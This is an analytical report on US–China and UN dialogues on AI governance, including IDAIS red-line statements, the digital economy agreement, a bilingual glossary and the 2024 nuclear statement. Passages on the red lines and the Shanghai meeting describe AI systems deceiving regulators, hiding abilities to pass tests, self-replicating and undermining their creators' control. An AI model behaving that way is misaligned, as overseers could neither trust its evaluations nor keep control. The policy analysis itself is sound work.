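Small-group talks work best on the first two problems, where a larger group could also do the most harm. Two rivals discussing how their armed forces might misread each other have good reason to talk without others present.

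Protecting a laboratory becomes an international matter when the company runs its model in a foreign data centre. A thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected one, so the host country's rules on security and staff vetting matter as much as those where the company is based.

Releasing an open model changes who has to deal with its risks. Anyone can download open models, and the 2026 Singapore document puts them between 3 and 12 months behind the best closed models. It also says that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily and that nobody can undo a release. Before publication, a handful of developers can test a model and decide to hold it back, though a single developer outside the US and China could still publish something similar. Once a model is public, hospitals, banks and power companies everywhere have to protect themselves. For biological risks, the document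 recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide, because an attacker refused by one supplier can try another.

Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that American and Chinese officials proposed a system in September 2026 for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. A bilateral system is well suited to avoiding misunderstandings between the two countries. But a new kind of AI-assisted fraud might appear first in Manila or Lagos and never count as a threat to either country's security. To catch it early, developers would need reports from those places, using the same categories as everyone else.

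A small number of people can also represent many countries. The first Pugwash conference had 22 scientists from 10 nations, according to New America's *To Achieve Global AI Cooperation, We Need Multidisciplinary Dialogues*, which proposes similar meetings on AI with civil society from the Global South. That was fewer people than signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The need to keep meetings small enough for frank talk is therefore a poor reason to invite only two countries, though the handbook by Guest and colleagues is right that a badly chosen wider group could leave the Chinese side feeling outnumbered.

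On balance, talks among a few participants are a good place to begin on crises and on the training of frontier models. For the other problems listed in the table, those participants can draft a proposal but can't carry it out.

### The UN Global Dialogue

All 193 UN member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* explains that many countries prefer working through the UN because they don't want to depend on technology and rules they had no part in making. Research ICT Africa's *AI Futures* (2026) set out African priorities in advance so that others would not decide the agenda alone.

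Edelman had warned a few days earlier that "intergovernmental" usually means that companies and civil society are excluded, but both attended in Geneva. Brookings reports that people and organisations had also sent more than 1,500 written submissions over the previous six months. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Because "safety" can cover both loss of control and biased loan decisions, the ranking doesn't show which harms those groups most wanted to discuss.

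The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries with and without it, safety, and human rights and oversight. The 193 countries had little time to discuss four such large themes in detail over two days. The United States took part only at working level. At a private discussion that Brookings summarised, several experts still saw the meeting as a partial success, and more than one called it the first real chance for governments in the South to shape global AI governance, though others found it abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

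Some outsiders had hoped for firmer results from the Geneva session. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggested aiming for a roadmap with a common framework for testing frontier models, but Brookings' account of the session mentions no such framework. In September, Singapore's foreign minister called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). His call suggests that the Geneva session had not produced them.

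The UN meeting fills one gap by letting governments that had no seat at the US–China dialogues state their views publicly. But it is a Track 1 forum with guests and serves a different purpose from Track 2. A Brazilian scientist can't use a plenary session to ask an OpenAI engineer why a safeguard failed, or to try out an idea that her government might later disown.

The Dialogue could still help smaller meetings reach a wider audience. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a plan for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator and leave smaller coalitions free to work on shared priorities. UNDP was already working with Singaporean partners in May to link the scientists' meeting to Geneva. Under such an arrangement, a dozen experts could draft a common form for reporting incidents in private, and governments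 from every region could ask for changes before anyone adopted it.

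## Published outputs: which topics were taken up

Published texts are outsiders' best evidence of which topics the dialogues have taken up, and a form that experts draft in private is useful to others only once it is published. In May 2024, Concordia AI counted only two of eight dialogues as mainly about frontier AI safety. If that gap has narrowed, later texts should cover more of the severe risks or include more on how to deal with them.

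IDAIS has published a statement after each of its five meetings, so it is the easiest series to follow over time. The digital economy group publishes agreed recommendations, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group has published its glossary.

### IDAIS from Ditchley to London

The scientists who met at Ditchley Park in October 2023 mainly wanted governments to know which powerful models existed. They proposed that anyone who created, sold or used a model above a certain level of capability, including an open-source copy, should have to register it. Governments would also monitor large data centres, track AI incidents and require developers to submit to outside audits. If a system crossed a red line, every copy would have to be shut down immediately. In the text CHAI published, the scientists also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on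 safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

That one-third share is the only figure in the recommendations. The scientists did not say how capable a model had to be before its owner had to register it, what the red lines were, or how anyone would shut down copies that other people had already downloaded.

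IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024) lists five red lines. Each contains a term that someone would still have to define before a regulator could use the red line.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | What remains to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help | Whether a company can approve a whole research programme or must approve each change |
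| Power seeking | Act to increase its power and influence "unduly" | How much is undue |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | How large an increase is substantial, and compared with what |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How serious, and how much human help makes an attack no longer autonomous |
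| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines | How often is "consistently", and how anyone would notice |

The deception line protects the other four, because a model could otherwise pass a regulator's test by hiding an ability, such as copying itself to another server. The cyberattack line covers only attacks that AI carries out "autonomously", so a criminal who uses AI to write the attack code but launches every step himself may not cross it, however much damage he does.

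To enforce the red lines, the scientists proposed that countries register large training runs as well as finished models. A country would gain access to global markets only if an international audit found that its rules met a common standard. The scientists did not specify in the text who would carry out the audit. The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. When the scientists presented the red lines at a private meeting in Beijing, Chinese officials expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything.

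After setting out what AI must not do, the scientists met in Venice that September and addressed how governments would check compliance. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

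Monitoring would continue after release. The signatories suggested central databases of incidents and automatic checks that shut a model down if someone runs it outside the conditions it was designed for. National authorities would meet in an international body to agree on incident reporting and contingency plans. New research funds would pay to develop ways to verify what developers, and eventually other governments, say about their models. One possible method is to put verification mechanisms on AI chips.

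Futurism complained that the Venice statement was relatively vague about the risks and how they might come about. The criticism is fair, since the text does not name biological weapons or cyberattacks, although it refers readers back to the Beijing red lines. The safety case requirement is a harder problem because the signatories wrote that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. It is therefore unclear how a developer could produce a convincing quantitative analysis. If no developer can, the requirement is in effect a ban on models above the threshold, and the statement doesn't make clear whether the signatories wanted one.

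The spending demand also weakened. The Beijing scientists repeated the call for one third, again addressing both developers and government funders. In Venice they asked only that the new funds grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development. The London statement gives no figure or fraction for safety spending.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 was about deception. According to IDAIS, the scientists called for:

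- safety evaluations, adversarial testing and monitoring before and after release
- red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards
- research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safety afterwards

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) found that much of the Shanghai statement echoed earlier ones. The evidence was new. Earlier signatories had described the risks as largely in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. This behaviour is close to what the Beijing red line on deception forbids.

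Days later, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had co-hosted the meeting, released a risk framework it had written with Concordia AI. The framework has red lines and early-warning indicators for cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, deception, self-replication, collusion between systems, and AI research outside human control. A companion report gives the results of testing 18 models against them. This is the closest anyone connected with the series has come to turning its red lines into tests. IDAIS may not have prompted the work, however, because the laboratory's director had been promoting his own scheme of yellow and red lines since 2024.

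### The London statement

In April 2026 the scientists met at the Royal Society in London and wrote about misuse. They predicted that people with very little capacity would within a year gain some state-level cyberattack abilities, and thought some damage was already likely. The full text is in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR).

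The recommendations on cyberattack are the most practical in the series. Governments and developers would agree on levels of hacking ability that trigger tests before release and, where necessary, a delay. They would write these into a legal compact because the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary promises alone. Trusted defenders would get early access to a new model to repair weaknesses before attackers found them, and developers would check the identity of anyone using the most dangerous capabilities. Countries would share signs of AI-enabled attacks. Over the longer term, public money would fund replacing old systems and rewriting software in languages that prevent common memory errors.

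On biology, the scientists wanted governments to require suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen orders. They also recommended levels of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to models that might carry high biological risk so that they could test them. Only vetted researchers would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data until better defences exist.

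The London signatories thought a delay before release was especially important for models with open weights, which anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after release. They also recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data. They acknowledged that this would not be a lasting solution on its own, but thought it might slow the spread of that knowledge while researchers develop something better.

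These proposals go well beyond the 2024 statements but remain vague in places. The Ditchley, Beijing, Venice and London texts all rely on thresholds, and none gives a number. This is understandable, since a fixed limit on computing power can soon go out of date and a meeting of two or three days is too short to calibrate a test of hacking skill. Still, the scientists could have proposed a test and left governments to choose the pass mark.

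The absence of the red lines is more surprising. The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list at future meetings, but neither the Venice nor the London text adds to it. In London they wrote that some frontier systems could carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks, but they didn't say whether any system had crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Red lines lose much of their value if the people who set them don't report whether they have been crossed.

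IDAIS was also not the first to publish on AI and biology. In July 2025, NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* argued that AI could make a biological weapon easier to build and increase the maximum harm it could do. The London scientists made both arguments nine months later.

### Two languages and a glossary

The London statement's English text describes trillions of dollars and millions of lives as at stake, while its official Chinese translation gives hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is presumably a translation error, but it means that Chinese officials read a lower estimate of the cost and a higher estimate of the deaths.

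The English and Chinese versions also define "non-state actors" differently in a footnote. The English footnote covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese one covers actors without a government's authorisation. The English definition could therefore include a private contractor that hacks on a government's orders, but the Chinese one excludes it. Two governments could promise to act together against non-state hackers and then disagree about whether the promise covered such a company.

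The Ditchley statement has a similar mismatch. In the English version, developers of the most advanced models "should" show to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese version, they must do so to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds much more like a licence.

The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, published in August 2024 and updated in January 2026, is meant to expose differences of this kind. China Focus describes it as a set of parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms used in national security. Where the two sides mean different things, a reader can see both meanings rather than a compromise that neither government uses. China Focus considers the glossary's definitions of terms such as "frontier model" and "autonomous capability" more precise than either government's.

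The double meaning of the Chinese word for "safety" shows why such definitions are useful. The participants in the October 2025 digital economy round wrote that Americans use "AI security" mostly to mean chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber operations and loss of control. An American who proposed talks on AI security could therefore mean weapons and loss of control but get a reply about content rules.

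However, a glossary is weak evidence of which topics were covered. An entry shows that the participants thought a word worth defining, but not that they discussed the related danger or agreed on what to do about it. The definitions have also had limited reach. China Focus points out that there is no mechanism for incorporating them into the work of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

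### The digital economy agreement

The agreement that the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published after the October 2025 round is mainly about trade and technology. Participants on both sides thought that tariffs and export controls had hurt both economies and that a complete separation would be "unbearable".

They expected the US to keep restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips while allowing some exports of less advanced ones. They thought the restrictions had slowed Chinese AI at first, and that Chinese companies had responded by raising money, speeding up research and using more chips made at home. Heat, energy, cooling and materials now limit computing more than the manufacturing process does.

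The participants recommended assessing and licensing chips for uses unrelated to national security. They proposed a joint technical group to clarify which exports need a licence and how a company can get off a control list. They also suggested that Chinese batteries could store power for American AI data centres, and that the United States should make it easier for Chinese chip and AI scholars to get conference visas.

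Some of their recommendations on AI concern severe risks. They recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They wanted both countries to promote red lines at the United Nations and elsewhere, and to invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks. They also wanted the two governments to make their methods of testing models compatible, which they considered more realistic in the near term than a single standard. The high-level dialogue on loss of control was another of these recommendations.

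The participants endorsed red lines without naming any, and did not say what should happen if a system crossed one. Biological weapons come up only in the explanation of what Americans mean by AI security. There is no mention of terrorists, criminals, or any arrangement for reporting an AI incident to the other country. The ban on attacking data centres has no provision for identifying the attacker, although governments usually deny such attacks.

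The participants recommended joint AI research in areas that are not sensitive for national security, and listed biotechnology among them, along with healthcare and green technology. This looks careless because, although much of biotechnology is harmless, a joint project could involve some of the biological data and capabilities that the London scientists wanted to restrict to vetted users. A biosecurity expert in either delegation might have caught the problem.

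The Venice scientists saw chips as a possible means of verifying what developers do, while the digital economy group discussed them as goods to license and sell. The Chinese chip experts in that group were well placed to judge whether an on-chip verification mechanism would work, or whether Chinese buyers would accept one, but the agreement covers neither question.

### Twelve topics compared

In the table, "detailed" means that the text sets out what a developer or government should do about the topic and gives some idea of how. "Mentioned" means that the text names the topic, states an aim or a ban without explaining how to put it into practice, or contains only a call for more talks. The marks for Shanghai come from the accounts by IDAIS and Concordia AI, which are shorter than the statement itself, so "absent" is less certain in that column than in the others.

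| Topic | Ditchley 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | Digital economy 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military and nuclear use | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Loss of control | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Biological misuse | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Detailed |
| Cyberattack | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Detailed |
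| Testing of models | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Mentioned | Detailed |
| Incident reporting | Mentioned | Absent | Detailed | Absent | Absent | Detailed, for cyberattacks only |
| Open-weight models | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Detailed |
| AI agents | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned, for biological models only |
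| Chips | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Detailed | Absent |
| Jobs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Mentioned | Absent |
| Companion chatbots | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |

A few of these marks are debatable. The Beijing statement is marked "mentioned" for military use because its provision on weapons makes no exception for governments, although it does not discuss battlefield use or nuclear command. The Ditchley statement is marked only "mentioned" for open-weight models because it calls for copies to be registered but does not explain how a government would find them.

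None of the twelve topics first appeared in IDAIS after 2024. Every topic in the London column had already come up, at least briefly, in Ditchley, Beijing or Venice. Coverage has deepened, substantially so for cyberattack, biological misuse and open-weight models. In 2024, cyberattack and biological misuse had one sentence each in the Beijing list, and by 2026 each had a full set of recommendations.

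IDAIS was already one of the two frontier safety dialogues in Concordia AI's 2024 count, so its later statements show that an existing safety series improved, not that other series took up safety. The digital economy agreement is a better test of whether the subject has spread, because that series also covers other subjects. Its participants clearly took loss of control seriously, since they asked for a separate dialogue on it, but they proposed little that a government could carry out. Comparing the agreement with the texts of earlier rounds would show whether even this was new.

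Coverage of loss of control fell from "detailed" to "mentioned" in London, but this is little cause for alarm. The organisers seem to choose a theme for each meeting, and they had devoted the whole previous meeting to deception. It would be more worrying if the next statement also had only one clause on loss of control.

### What is still missing

AI that speeds up AI research is the most serious omission. The Beijing scientists set a red line against systems that improve themselves without approval, but no later IDAIS text explains what approval should involve. On this topic, the London signatories noted only that AI agents can help build new biological models. The subject can be discussed openly in China. Zheng Nanning, an academician who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at Shanghai's World AI Conference that July that progress would accelerate once AI ran its own training,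 and might exceed what humans could predict or control. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework has a red line on the subject. In 2024, Wasil and Durgin had found prominent people in both countries worried about an intelligence explosion, so the topic already had support on both sides.

An IDAIS meeting could make the Beijing red line specific enough to apply without discussing company secrets. The scientists could state which decisions in training a new model a person must always make, and what records a developer should keep to prove that a person made them.

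Military use of AI is missing from these outputs for a better reason. In their handbook, Guest and colleagues advise safety dialogues to avoid the topic, and members of the Brookings–Tsinghua group have published essays on it together. Leaving it out of the IDAIS statements probably makes them easier for Chinese scientists to sign.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, are the only topic absent from all six columns. The nearest passage is in the digital economy agreement, whose participants warned against both banning AI in education and leaving its use unrestricted. It is debatable whether this absence is a gap. Each government can regulate chatbots at home without the other's help, so rival governments have less reason to discuss them than biological weapons. But experts could compare which measures protect children without revealing anything about advanced models,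 and few subjects would be easier to explain to the public.

Participants in the digital economy discussions agreed that AI will affect employment and that both countries need to study how. They are the right kind of group to discuss jobs, and a meeting of computer scientists would have little to add.

### Topics that participants discussed in private

A topic that is absent from the table may still have been discussed at length. In July 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua institutes and two Oxford groups held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI. People from industry, universities and international organisations attended under the Chatham House rule. Incident reporting would have been a natural subject. The Shanghai column has no entry for it, although the workshop took place in the same city within days of the IDAIS meeting.

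The Brookings–Tsinghua group may be another example. In the podcast Brookings published in July 2026, David Edelman said that Chinese and other contacts had told the Americans of real concern about AI and biology, especially about terrorists. He did not say at which meetings he had heard this.

Agendas give limited evidence of what was discussed. Tsinghua AIR lists early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance among the session topics in Venice, and all four are in the published statement. The published topics therefore appear to match those discussed at that meeting. However, the list is incomplete, and organisers would be unlikely to advertise a session they had decided to keep confidential.

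### Disagreements that a joint statement hides

Joint statements are also limited to what everyone was willing to sign. If 30 scientists favour a legal limit on training runs and two object, the limit may disappear from the text or turn into a call for more research. A reader can't tell this from a case where nobody raised the idea. Objections may explain why the demand for a third of research spending changed between the Beijing and Venice statements, or the drafters may have found the new wording better.

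Vague words can have the same effect. Two people who disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much can both sign a ban on "substantially" increasing someone's ability to make one. Each believes the other shares their view, and the disagreement comes out only when someone has to apply the rule.

Organisers can avoid some of this by publishing ideas that fell short of agreement. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, did so in its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). It states that the report's specific red lines and recommendations gained notable backing in the discussions but did not have every participant's support. The resulting list is wider than Beijing's and includes psychological exploitation and children's safety, autonomous weapons and military escalation, and AI control of critical infrastructure. It therefore covers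 two of the subjects that are scarce or missing in the table, or close equivalents.

An idea described only as having "notable support" carries less authority than a statement signed by leading scientists from both countries, so a minister can ignore it more easily. IDAIS could keep its signed statement and add a page of unresolved disagreements, giving the arguments on each side without names, as the Chatham House rule allows. The Brookings–Tsinghua group already prints two definitions when the two countries use a word differently, and scientists who cannot agree on a threshold could likewise print two thresholds.

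## Accounts by participants: what former officials contribute

Participants are the only source for much of what happens in a private dialogue, because it is never published. Many of those who have spoken publicly are former officials, whom organisers also rely on to pass messages to governments.

Participants have reasons to judge the meetings favorably. They keep going because they think the meetings are worthwhile, and some belong to institutions that raise money for them. Their accounts are most reliable on what they saw and least reliable on what governments would have done without the meetings. Their admissions of failure deserve extra weight. Ryan Hass of Brookings said on its July 2026 podcast that some rounds feel as though nobody is making progress. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought her dialogue had met its original aims, but that tension between the two countries had limited its results.

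### What they say happens

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a Track 2 series on military AI around 2020. The series met in Thailand in May 2024. When he joined, the American and Chinese participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He told DefenseScoop that they were "talking past each other" until both sides put their definitions in writing. Where the Americans said "system", for example, the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

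A former senior US official, speaking anonymously in the same series, described an exercise with two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. In the scenario, a weapon from one country hits a plane from the other and kills the pilot because of an error in the weapon's algorithm. Participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. According to the official, this persuaded the Chinese side, which had preferred to discuss broad principles, to go into detail.

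The group then worked on standards for testing military AI, including how a country should investigate an accident and keep the weapon out of use until it had fixed the fault. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) describes a set of model practices for such testing that took nearly two years of Track 2 discussion, evidently in the same series. This supports the official's claim about how detailed the talks were, but it doesn't show that either military follows the practices.

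In one uncomfortable exchange about acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a 75% safety level. The Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident, and he replied, "One dead American?" The former American official who described the exchange thought the Chinese official might have been joking. Unless the American was using "official" loosely, his account also suggests that a serving Chinese official may have attended a meeting described as Track 2.

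In the Brookings–Tsinghua series, the two delegations took turns writing hypothetical crises. Jacquelyn Schneider said in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that the differences between their scenarios showed which dangers each side feared most. According to Founders Pledge, Chinese participants often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line in formal sessions, then speak more openly during breaks. This fits with Samm Sacks's remark about candour in private talks.

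### How an idea gets into government and back

Founders Pledge calls one benefit of Track 2 a "diplomatic subsidy", meaning that outside experts do work that diplomats have no time for. David Edelman, who has worked in government, agrees that officials can't spend 100 hours on a dialogue or write 50 pages on every question. A professor could do that work too, but a former official also knows which office needs it and whom to call there.

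Sarah Beran, who directed China policy on President Biden's National Security Council, has described how, after China suspended military talks in August 2022, unofficial meetings served to test terms for resuming them.

The terms needed testing because the two sides disagreed about what such talks were for. Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China's military, described this disagreement during the suspension, in USIP's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication*. He wrote that the Chinese believed Americans wanted "crisis management" so they could keep provoking China safely. The Chinese preferred "crisis prevention", which Americans suspected was a way to extract changes in US policy. Swaine suggested calling the whole subject "reassurance and conflict avoidance" and trying out that term in unofficial talks first.

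His label may not have been one of the terms tested, but it is a convenient example of how a former official could carry such an idea:

1. Before the meeting, she asks her old colleagues what they would like to know and what she should avoid. The Americans who went to Thailand met Pentagon officials beforehand.
2. At the meeting she presents the new label as her own idea. One of Founders Pledge's interviewees called this a "trial balloon", because her government can disown it.
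3. She notes who objects, who defers to whom, and what people say at dinner that they didn't say in the session.
4. Both sides report home. She may give a formal briefing or, as the anonymous official put it, "debrief over a beer".
5. Officials compare her report with intelligence and with what they have heard from other dialogues. If they believe it, they can propose the label officially with less risk of an embarrassing refusal.
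6. At the next round she brings back their reaction, and the Chinese participants bring back their own government's.

At their November 2023 summit, Biden and Xi agreed to resume high-level military communication. A year later the two sides were again holding defence policy talks and maritime safety meetings, and their regional commanders were in contact, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Beran's account makes it plausible that unofficial meetings helped the two sides find terms both could accept. But finding terms is easier once leaders want to talk, and by then both presidents had wider reasons for repairing relations.

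An episode from 2020 is better evidence that messages from these dialogues reach officials, because the witness was on the side that received the message. That summer, parts of the Chinese military apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had signalled this fear through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues with American institutions. The warning reached Pentagon leaders, who used an official telephone link to tell the Chinese that no attack was coming. The account comes from one anonymous source, and American intelligence might have detected the fear anyway. It also concerns an urgent warning, which officials have more reason to read than a proposal on AI.

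### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan says years of Track 2 talks made this statement possible, which is the strongest claim made for unofficial diplomacy on AI.

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua series say something similar. Colin Kahl, who led its American delegation, said participants in the dialogue had agreed on human control of nuclear launches, which the presidents then endorsed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of discussions in the series with laying the groundwork for the presidents' decision.

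In April 2024, seven months before Lima, Brookings wrote that the two teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. So they did not invent this agreement after Lima to claim credit.

However, the American government had the idea without their help. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former officials trace it to the National Security Commission on AI, which recommended limits in 2021. One of them, Chris McGuire, suggested a pledge at the White House that year and recalls that Pentagon staff found it odd. The pledge went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the main statement of US nuclear policy. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the National Security Council's senior director for arms control, says the government then spent a couple of years seeking a matching statement from China.

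Other records confirm this official effort. American officials wanted an agreement on the subject before the November 2023 summit but didn't get one, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was to continue the discussion with Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. In spring 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says the Lima sentence took more than a year to negotiate.

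China's agreement needs explaining because two months before Lima, it had declined to join about 60 countries in a declaration in Seoul that included human control of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. The wording suggests a possible reason.

| Date | Text | What humans must control | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision | Not asked to sign |
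| By April 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua understanding | The final decision to use nuclear weapons | Chinese experts agreed |
| September 2024 | Seoul declaration | All actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons | Did not join |
| November 2024 | Lima statement | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Xi agreed |

China stayed out of the broad version, which could affect many systems that help leaders decide, such as those that detect an incoming attack. But its experts and then its president accepted a narrow one. The dialogue had therefore identified a version that China could accept, months before the presidents adopted it. That would have been valuable to Sullivan if he knew about it.

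The dialogue may also have made the idea seem less American. Lawfare suggests that China might have discounted the proposal simply because it came from a rival. Chinese experts who had already agreed to the principle could have presented it to their own government on its merits.

But there are other good explanations for the shorter wording. Negotiators who can't agree on a long sentence usually cut it until they can, so they might have reached the short version without help. The settings also differed, since the Seoul text was a declaration by dozens of countries and the Lima text was a sentence agreed between two presidents. The White House readout mentions the official AI dialogue and UN resolutions but not Track 2, though that omission means little because governments value unofficial talks partly for their deniability.

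The government may also have influenced the dialogue. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the administration that wrote the 2022 pledge, and led the delegation after he left. He could have brought the government's principle into the dialogue. But the series had discussed AI and nuclear use well before he arrived, so he can't have introduced the whole subject.

Even if unofficial talks did persuade China, it is unclear which talks were responsible. Shanahan's own series was discussing military AI. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* describes another process, which held four roundtables on AI in nuclear command and consulted the disarmament ambassadors of the five recognised nuclear powers. A long-running Track 2 dialogue also covered nuclear strategy. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Liu (2024) called it an important channel between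 US and Chinese think tanks.

Three kinds of record could settle the question. The drafts that Sullivan's and Wang's teams exchanged would show when the wording narrowed. The American participants' briefing notes would show whether officials had heard of the narrow version by then. The Chinese participants' reports to their government, and any internal paper that cited them, would matter most because China was the side that changed its position. If the official drafts were already narrow before the experts agreed, the experts probably just repeated the official wording. If the drafts narrowed soon after a briefing, Shanahan's claim would be much more plausible.

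None of these records is public. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), reporters in Lima asked how Beijing had come to agree, and Sullivan answered that he couldn't speak for its decision-making. It is reasonable to believe, on the present evidence, that Track 2 helped. To say that it "made possible" the agreement goes too far, since the American government had the idea, wanted the agreement and negotiated it.

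### AI on the agenda of the 2023 summit

Biden and Xi agreed on seven outcomes at their November 2023 summit, including official talks on AI. The anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among them without Track 2, because the subject is so complicated that officials had to become comfortable with it before recommending it to their leaders.

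That is a plausible account of how officials prepare a summit. They avoid topics on which they can't predict the other side's reaction, and years of unofficial talks would have given them some idea of what to expect. The account also reflects well on the witness, who had spent those years in the talks.

Track 2 dialogue is a weak explanation for why AI was on the summit's agenda. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) noted that by November 2023 Biden had signed a sweeping executive order on AI and his administration was promoting global rules for its military use. In the same article, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund said that China had signalled interest in discussing rules and that the White House wanted to engage it on nuclear command. With both governments interested, AI would very likely have come up without Track 2. Track 2 may have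 made officials more willing to offer a continuing dialogue rather than a single conversation, and the papers they wrote for the president before the summit could show whether it did.

### What former officials add and what they cost

All the routes that Founders Pledge describes depend on getting good ideas to people who can use them and warnings to people who will believe them. Former officials help with both. They are also used to keeping secrets, which reassures governments that a conversation about nuclear weapons won't be reported in the press. Shanahan and his colleague gave their interviews on condition that DefenseScoop publish nothing until the Thailand meeting had ended.

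Former officials may also return to government. Founders Pledge sees dialogues as a way to train people who understand both AI and China, and Western governments have very few such people. An official who has spent five years arguing with the same Chinese experts should be less likely to misread them in a negotiation.

One drawback is that people tend to discuss what they know. Shanahan's series went from autonomous weapons to testing weapons and investigating accidents, and in 2024 it planned to take up chemical and biological weapons made with AI. That last topic is a central one in frontier AI safety, so former officials can clearly widen an agenda, but they reach new topics by way of weapons. Such a group would be unlikely to discuss jobs or chatbots for children at length.

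Former officials' backgrounds can also change what a topic means. When asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking, Schneider said the concern in these discussions was that it would replace human decisions about starting and escalating wars. In that scenario, leaders hand a decision to a machine. The scientists at IDAIS worry more about a system that takes control without permission, which requires different safeguards. A list of topics would hide this difference because both concerns would be recorded as "loss of control".

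A second drawback is former officials' limited technical knowledge. Vaddi, who worked on the nuclear pledge, admits that he can't keep up with McGuire in a conversation about what AI can do in his own field, and says the same of many people in nuclear policy. His admission is valuable because he gains nothing by it. It suggests that former officials could agree on a principle for nuclear command without knowing how to check whether a real system follows it.

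Organisers seem to be addressing this. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue described the participants in an earlier process on AI-enabled weapons as academics and former officials with military, diplomatic, intelligence, weapons design and legal backgrounds. CNAS describes the testing group similarly, but lists computer science and corporate backgrounds instead of weapons design. Both descriptions come from the organisers and give no numbers, so the testing group may include only one computer scientist.

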